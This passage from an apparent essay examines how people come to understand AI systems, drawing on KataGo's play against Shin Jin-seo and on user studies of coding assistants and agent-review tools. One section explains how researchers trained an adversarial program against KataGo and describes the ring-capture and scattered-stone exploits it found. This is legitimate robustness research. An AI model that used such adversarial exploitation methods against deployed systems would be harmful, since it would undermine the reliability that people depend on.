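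The results show that people can be good partners for an engine without being especially good at chess. They don't show that working with the engine taught players how it decides, because tournament scores reflect the players' other advantages as well as any knowledge of the engine. Players also choose which tournaments to enter, so the grandmasters who enter team events may not be typical. Researchers would have learned more by asking players to predict the engine's recommendation before each consultation.

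### A flaw that ordinary play did not reveal

By 2022 Go players had studied and played against superhuman programs for about five years, and KataGo had become one of their main tools. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained another program to beat KataGo, and described the result in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Amateurs could beat their program, but it won against KataGo by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudged.

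The training depended on close access to KataGo. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, the adversarial program used its own network to choose its future moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first played against an early version of KataGo and moved on to a better-trained one whenever it was winning half of its games.

One strategy it found was to secure a corner and scatter a few easily captured stones elsewhere. This won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search, a version that plays its network's first suggestion instead of looking ahead. Even without search, KataGo was about as strong as the top 100 European players. The strategy relied on a technicality, since KataGo stopped playing before removing the scattered stones, and the computer scoring rules counted them.

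A later version of the adversarial program exposed a more fundamental weakness. It let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. Husna (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, gives the program's success rate as more than 97% even when KataGo did some searching ahead.

People could then use the weakness themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the research organisation FAR AI, learned the strategy from the adversarial program's games and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Wolens guessed in *A human has beat an AI* that KataGo's developers had already fixed the problem. But Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack.

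Players had apparently not discovered this flaw in years of ordinary use. The rare flaws in the earlier calculation had a fixed chance of appearing in each game, but the chance of this one appearing depends on how people play. Good players have no reason to make the slow and apparently bad moves that set the trap, so thousands more games between KataGo and people who were trying to win might not have revealed it. The adversarial program found the trap because its training rewarded any way of beating KataGo, however bad the moves would have been against anyone else.

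Pelrine's success is also good evidence that he understood KataGo, in the sense of knowing when it would err. To win, he had to predict that KataGo would leave the ring undefended, and he was right nearly every time. He learned this from examples that an automated search had selected, much as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts through selected examples. His knowledge was narrow and would not have helped him predict KataGo's moves in a normal game.

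Ordinary users find some of KataGo's mistakes. Morse describes an online group whose members share positions that the program misreads, usually complicated fights over whether a group of stones will survive. The developers train KataGo on these positions, so a player's knowledge of its errors can soon be out of date.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He is known as "Shin-telligence" because his style resembles an AI program's, and he had studied KataGo for years. NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？* (2026) reports that he credits this study for his top ranking. Shin drew on unusually long experience with one system in the series, which was not a controlled test.

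KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo a handicap of two stones, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two because people cannot beat the program in an even game and he thought three would favour him. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, which he considered enough for it to find its best move every time.

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) puts the handicap more exactly at 18.5 points. In the games he won, the handicap minus his winning margin is the number of points he lost to KataGo during play. In the first game, he resigned when KataGo led by 28.8 points, so that lead is added to the handicap.

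| Game | Result | Moves | Points lost to KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | about 47 |
| 19 July | Shin Jin-seo won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin Jin-seo won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

Shin had made a forecast specific enough to check. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he gave himself less than a 10% chance if a game turned into a fight, and 60% to 70% if he could reach the endgame, when the players settle the last boundaries. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead.

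The first game showed how much this plan depended on familiar positions. On its second move, KataGo placed a stone unusually far from one of his in a corner. He thought the move might have been a mistake that lost about a point, but said it had made a month of preparation useless. According to Morse, he concluded that KataGo was no longer playing the best moves and was trying to exploit him, so he became too defensive and then overcompensated by starting a fight. If so, a single surprise worsened the mental model of one of KataGo's most experienced students.

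In the second game, KataGo began a sequence he had memorised, one of the longest standard sequences to come out of AI analysis. One wrong move in it can ruin a player's position. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, by which time a quarter of the board was settled. Morse points out that KataGo's calculations don't account for an opponent who has memorised the answers, in this case from KataGo itself. Later, he split a large group of White's stones in the centre. This started the kind of fight he had meant to avoid, but he won it.

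His plan worked best in the third game, in which his chances of winning never fell below 95%, according to figures in the Korea Times that may come from KataGo or a similar program. He had based the plan on a prediction that KataGo would always play the best move, which analysis programs mark with a blue spot. He described being "too perfect" as its weakness. Losing players often gamble on a risky move in the hope of a mistake, but he had noticed that KataGo does not, even when it is far behind.

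This was accurate and useful knowledge about how KataGo decides, but it applied to KataGo as the organisers had set it up. The program has a handicap mode in which it plays more aggressively against a weaker opponent. It was trained for this mode in games between a version that looks further ahead and one that looks less far. Morse says the organisers had turned some of these features down, and that the sponsors may turn them up for a match next year. A player who relied on KataGo never taking risks could then be badly surprised.

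In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), Shin Jin-seo says that success in Go goes to players who can adapt AI moves to their own game, not to whoever copies them best. He says that top players have already memorised most of the blue spots, the moves AI recommends, but that nobody can copy everything. Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* quotes a passage from his book that describes real study with AI as imagining and calculating moves beyond the ones it recommends. This is one expert's opinion of his own learning, but it fits the finding that much of the improvement in professional Go came from moves that differed from the programs' choices.

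He also says that AI has greatly improved how people play the opening and the endgame, while the middle of the game still decides who wins. The professional records support this for the opening and the middle. Morse offers a possible reason. He thinks Shin Jin-seo calculated sequences at least as well as KataGo during the series, but that a person who can see three ways to finish ahead often can't tell which is best. KataGo is far better at this, and it relies on a network that players cannot read.

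Three games are too few to show how much he had learned. Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who have the same handicap. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so he was probably doing better than that. With a 30% chance in each game, the probability would be about 0.22, which is not especially surprising. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) reports that he had put his own chance of beating KataGo at about 10%.

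Shin Jin-seo's practice results are no clearer. Before the series, he said he had begun to win more practice games with two stones, apparently against a program of similar strength. In the later interview with Seoul Shinmun, he said he had never beaten KataGo with two stones in practice, even when it was weaker and had less time. After winning, he said he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, told the Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with three stones. He may be right, but after those ten years there are no top professionals who have trained without AI to compare them with.

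## Studies of people working with language models and agents

Chess and Go players study programs to improve their own play, but people who use language models at work usually just want the code, spreadsheet or report. A programmer who asks a model to write part of a program can learn how that code works, for instance that it retries a failed download three times, which helps her repair it later. She can also learn how the model behaves, perhaps that it leaves out such retries unless she asks for them, so she knows what to check in the next program. Researchers have mostly tested what people know about the output or about one completed piece of work, so there is much less evidence on how well people understand the model.

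### Code that people did not write

People can finish a job with a language model without learning about either the work or the model's decisions. In interviews for *Beyond the Commit* (2026), one developer said that if the code works, "then you just accept it". Developers also said that they valued writing code themselves, and that knowing the code well seemed to help them fix problems faster once the software was in use.

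People also feel less ownership of code that a model helped to write. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who had used ChatGPT regarded an average of 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% for those who had worked without AI. Eleven of the 29 ChatGPT users named it as a co-author or the main author. These figures are weak evidence of how well participants understood the code, because a student can understand a line without feeling that it is hers.

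Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant, 26 to each group. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. None of the participants had used Trio before, but all had instructions and could search the web. The assistant, a chatbot based on the older model GPT-4o, could see a participant's code and write a complete solution to either task.

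Participants then took a 27-point quiz without AI. They had to find errors in code, work out what code did, and answer questions about the ideas behind Trio. Those who had worked without the assistant scored 4.15 points higher on average. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random member of that group would outscore a random member of the AI group about 70% of the time. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, although 4.15/27 is 15.4%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the group averages as 50% and 67% in its account of the trial, but a chart in that account shows the higher average as about 65%.

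The assistant did not save much time either. People who had it finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, all of them completed the second task, while four people without it did not.

The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, and Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had made more errors themselves. The median was three errors per person without the assistant and one with it. Some errors, such as forgetting to make the program wait for an operation to finish, came from misunderstanding Trio. A programmer who gets a warning about such an error finds out that she has misunderstood the library, whereas one who pastes in working code may never find out. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

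### Different ways of using the assistant

Results varied widely around the average among the people who had the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their screens and sorted the participants into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
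| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who worked without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so the extra time alone does not seem to have helped.

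Nobody assigned people to these six groups, however. A programmer who already understands programs that do several things at once can ask good questions about Trio, while one who is lost may only be able to ask for a solution. The high scorers may have learned from the assistant's explanations, or they may have scored well without them. Anthropic says that this part of the analysis does not establish cause and effect. The most interesting comparison, between people who asked questions after receiving code and people who only took the code, involves six people. For a stronger test, researchers could give everyone the same code and randomly choose who may ask about it.

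The quiz tested what people knew about Trio, not whether they could predict what the assistant would write or when its code would fail. The tasks also offered few opportunities to learn this, since the assistant could solve both. The study therefore shows that people who work with an AI system can learn less about their own task than people who work alone. It did not test whether they learn more about the system than they would from reading an explanation.

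### Controlling a spreadsheet agent step by step

An agent is an AI system that carries out a job in many steps, using software as it goes. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel and pauses along the way to show the user the formula it has applied, the cells that formula affects and a short explanation. At each pause, the user can ask a question, correct that step, or go back and try a different approach while keeping the original. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of the cells.

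The researchers compared PISTA with a version of the same agent without these features. That version made all its changes to the spreadsheet at once and then summarised what it had done. Sixteen people used both versions, on two financial tasks of similar difficulty. One task was to calculate order prices from a separate price list, summarise the costs and colour-code the results.

After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the parts of each explanation that fell into any of five categories:

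- a step the agent took or its result
- how or why a change came about
- a formula or piece of logic
- something the agent got wrong
- a specific column, cell or value

The average count was 4.38 with PISTA and 2.94 with the stripped-down agent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). Explanations of the stripped-down agent's work dealt mainly with its errors, while those of PISTA's work covered more of its steps and formulas.

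Sabouri and colleagues call this count a measure of depth, but it does not measure accuracy. Someone who says that the agent looked up each price and multiplied it by the quantity in column F gets credit for the detail, even if the quantities are in column G. PISTA had also just shown participants the names of the formulas and the reasons for using them, so they had more to repeat. It would have been more informative to show people a new spreadsheet with some missing prices and ask them to predict what the agent would do.

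Better explanations did not lead to noticeably better spreadsheets. On average, people met 53% of the task requirements with PISTA and 50% without its features. With PISTA, they also noticed slightly more problems (2.12 per session against 1.75), but this count includes problems that the tool pointed out.

Participants trusted PISTA more, and one said this made them feel less need to check thoroughly. Sabouri and colleagues call this calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability. To show that, they would need evidence that people trusted the agent more when it was right than when it was wrong. Almost half the requirements were unmet in both conditions, so some of the extra trust may have been a step towards overreliance.

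The experiment comes closer than most to comparing joint work with post hoc explanation, because one version let people take part in the work and the other only described it to them afterwards. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. But the people who took part also saw formulas and reasons that the summary left out, and the researchers didn't test a better review. They could have done so by giving a third group a recording of PISTA's steps, with the same formulas and explanations, after the agent had finished.

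### Reviewing an agent's work afterwards

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is already common. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers did little to monitor coding agents as the agents worked and relied more on checking the results. Giving these developers more to read would not necessarily help. The paper also cites Sheng and colleagues, who found that developers had trouble diagnosing problems from an agent's raw logs because the logs were so long.

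Wu and colleagues organised the same kind of information as a diagram. Their tool, Trace2Flow, turns the record of an agent's completed work into connected steps. Users can open a step to see its inputs and outputs, and can run it again. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed some tasks with the diagram and others without it. In both conditions they saw the instructions given to the agent, a checklist of its progress and the final result.

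Everyone watched a replay of an agent's earlier work, so people with the same task saw the same mistake. In one task, the agent had to sort news articles by topic, but the instructions sent the two groups of articles to the wrong places. In another, it had to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but then added them all again.

| | Without the chart | With the chart |
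|---|---|---|
| Main steps that people could recall | 78% | 94% |
| Tools that people could recall | 66% | 84% |
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.47 |
| Reviews that reached the correct verdict | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

All these differences were statistically significant. They show that people can learn a good deal about an agent's work after it has finished, if the account is well organised. Sabouri and colleagues may therefore dismiss better review too quickly. Neither study isolates the effect of timing, though, because in both the people who did better also had more information.

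Every task that people reviewed contained a mistake, so a reviewer who always said the agent had failed would have got a perfect score. The chart may have helped people find mistakes, or it may just have made them more suspicious. Including some tasks without mistakes would have distinguished the two. The interviews suggest that at least some people found real evidence in the chart. In a task about sorting books, one participant noticed that it had branches leading to two sheets when there should have been three.

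The chart helped reviewers most when the agent's mistake changed the chart's shape. For the misdirected news articles, five of six reviewers reached the right verdict with the chart, compared with one of six without it. For the repeated customer reviews, two of six did so with the chart and none of five without it. The chart showed that the agent had read the old reviews without using them, but it showed this through a missing connection, which is easy to overlook.

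How people checked also mattered. Those who looked only at the agent's results were right in one of ten reviews, and those who looked only at the chart were wrong in both of theirs. People who compared sources, for instance by checking the instructions against the result, were right in 17 of 23. They chose to do this, some perhaps because they already suspected a mistake, so these figures may overstate how much comparing sources would help people in general. One person who missed a mistake had seen three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, and assumed that the agent had assessed them properly.

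The chart is itself an explanation after the fact, and a language model helps to write it. Trace2Flow limits the model to steps that appear in the record of the agent's work and has it reconstruct how they fit together. The researchers checked and adjusted the tool on the same tasks they used in the study. On other tasks, the model might draw a connection that the agent never made, making the chart unfaithful, as a written reason can be. The user can partly guard against this by running a step again and comparing the output with what the agent produced.

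Participants also completed a related task after each review. They succeeded in 17 of 23 attempts when they could edit and rerun the chart, and in 13 of 23 when they wrote new instructions for the agent, but the difference was not significant. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because people could reuse the chart without remembering anything about the agent. Like the spreadsheet study, this one tested what people knew about work the agent had already done, not whether they could predict what it would do next.

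### Judging a model from a few answers

People make predictions of this kind whenever they decide what to give a model to do, usually based on what they have seen it do before. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from what they have seen a model do to what else it can do, and showed why a more capable model can give its users worse results.

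Suppose one model can answer only arithmetic questions, and a second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. People quickly learn to use the first only for arithmetic, and all the answers they get are right. People who see the second solve an advanced calculus problem assume it can do all three. If they ask it equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it can do more than the first.

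To find out how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey that asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to simple logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change them.

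Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted that a wrong answer would be more likely to affect people's beliefs than a right one (46% against 32%). People seem to reason that a model that fails an easy question will fail a hard one, but that success on an easy question is weak evidence about hard ones. This would be sensible for a human student, but the order of difficulty is not always the same for language models. Llama 2, for example, correctly tracked three footballers' positions after they swapped places, then failed on an almost identical question.

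The researchers used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to compare eight models. They scored each belief by

score = b if the model's answer is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

where b is the probability that a person gives to the model being right, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters. They then divided the total by the highest possible total. With α = 1, right and wrong answers count equally, which suits someone who will use the model whenever she thinks it is more likely than not to be right. With α = 99, it suits someone who wants to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models for the first kind of user (0.569) and the worst for the second (0.379).

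The scores reported by Vafa and colleagues for α = 99 support the conclusion that people would have been too confident in all eight models, and hardly more so in GPT-4 than in Alpaca, a much smaller model that scored best. This is more modest than the paper's own conclusion that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given its wrong answers a chance of roughly 62% of being right. For Alpaca, which scored 0.392, the figure is about 61%.

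The survey also gave people very little evidence, since each judgement followed a single answer from an unnamed model. BERT supplied the beliefs used in the comparison of models. Someone who works with one model every day sees far more of its answers, including many to similar questions. But people in the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues were slow to learn which topics an AI system was strong on. All eight models are now old, and what a user has learned about one model may not apply to the version that replaces it. Vafa and colleagues expected judgements to change as people became more familiar with language models, and recommended repeating the survey over time.

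Asking a model what it can do does not replace experience of working with it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers had models estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. All the models succeeded less often than they had predicted, although newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones. This experiment tested models without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that think at length before they answer.

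Designers could tell users more about a system's limits. One person interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that companies list what a product can do but rarely what it can't. A list of limits could save users many disappointing attempts, if the designers know the limits themselves.

### Agents that work faster than people can follow

A person who shares a task with an agent may still have little opportunity to take part. Suppose the agent takes 120 actions in ten minutes and she needs 30 seconds to understand each one. She can follow 20 of them, or a sixth. With four such agents running at once, she can follow about 4% of their actions. If the agents waited for her to understand every action, the work would take an hour with one agent and four hours with four, which would defeat the purpose of using them.

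She will probably let the agents finish and read their summaries. She is still working with them in a sense, because she chose the goal and will use the result, but she learns about their decisions the same way as someone reading a post hoc explanation. She may not know that an agent chose between two ways of handling duplicate records, so she will not think to ask about it.

PISTA reduces the number of pauses by grouping minor actions together. The agent pauses only when it changes data or calculations, or makes a choice that affects later steps. If eight of the 120 actions need a pause, the person can review them in four minutes. But PISTA's rules determine what she sees, so she could miss an important assumption inside a grouped step. Pausing at the right moment also doesn't guarantee that someone can predict what comes next. In an earlier trial of a simpler version, five of eight people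 hesitated to correct the agent because they couldn't tell how a change would affect later steps.

Wu and colleagues cite research by Zhou and colleagues on when an agent should ask a person to check its work. Frequent requests interrupt the work, but if the agent waits until the end, errors can build on one another and become harder to fix. Approving a plan before the agent starts is quicker, but Sabouri and colleagues cite a study in which flawed plans that seemed plausible easily misled people.

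When several agents work together, designers also have to decide who sees the messages between them. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own jobs. Some wanted complete records so they could find the source of an error. One thought that developers need this detail, but that a summary that helps other users trust the system serves those users better. The study did not test what anyone understood, and people who build such systems may misjudge what other users need. If designers follow this advice, most users will see even less of how these systems reach decisions than their developers do.

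These studies support the claim that people often see only the end of an agent's work, but none measured how an agent's speed or the number of agents affects what people learn. The two experiments used one agent at a time on short tasks. Researchers could give people the same agent at different speeds, or one agent and then three, and afterwards ask them to predict an agent's choices in a new task.

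People who delegate many tasks still get some experience of how an agent behaves, because each finished task is another example. But they learn from a mistake only if they notice it. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people noticed about 30% of mistakes without the chart and 65% with it. If someone needs to notice the same kind of mistake three times before she expects it, the agent would have to make it about ten times without the chart (3/0.30) and about five times with it (3/0.65). It would probably take longer outside a study, where nobody has asked her to look for mistakes.
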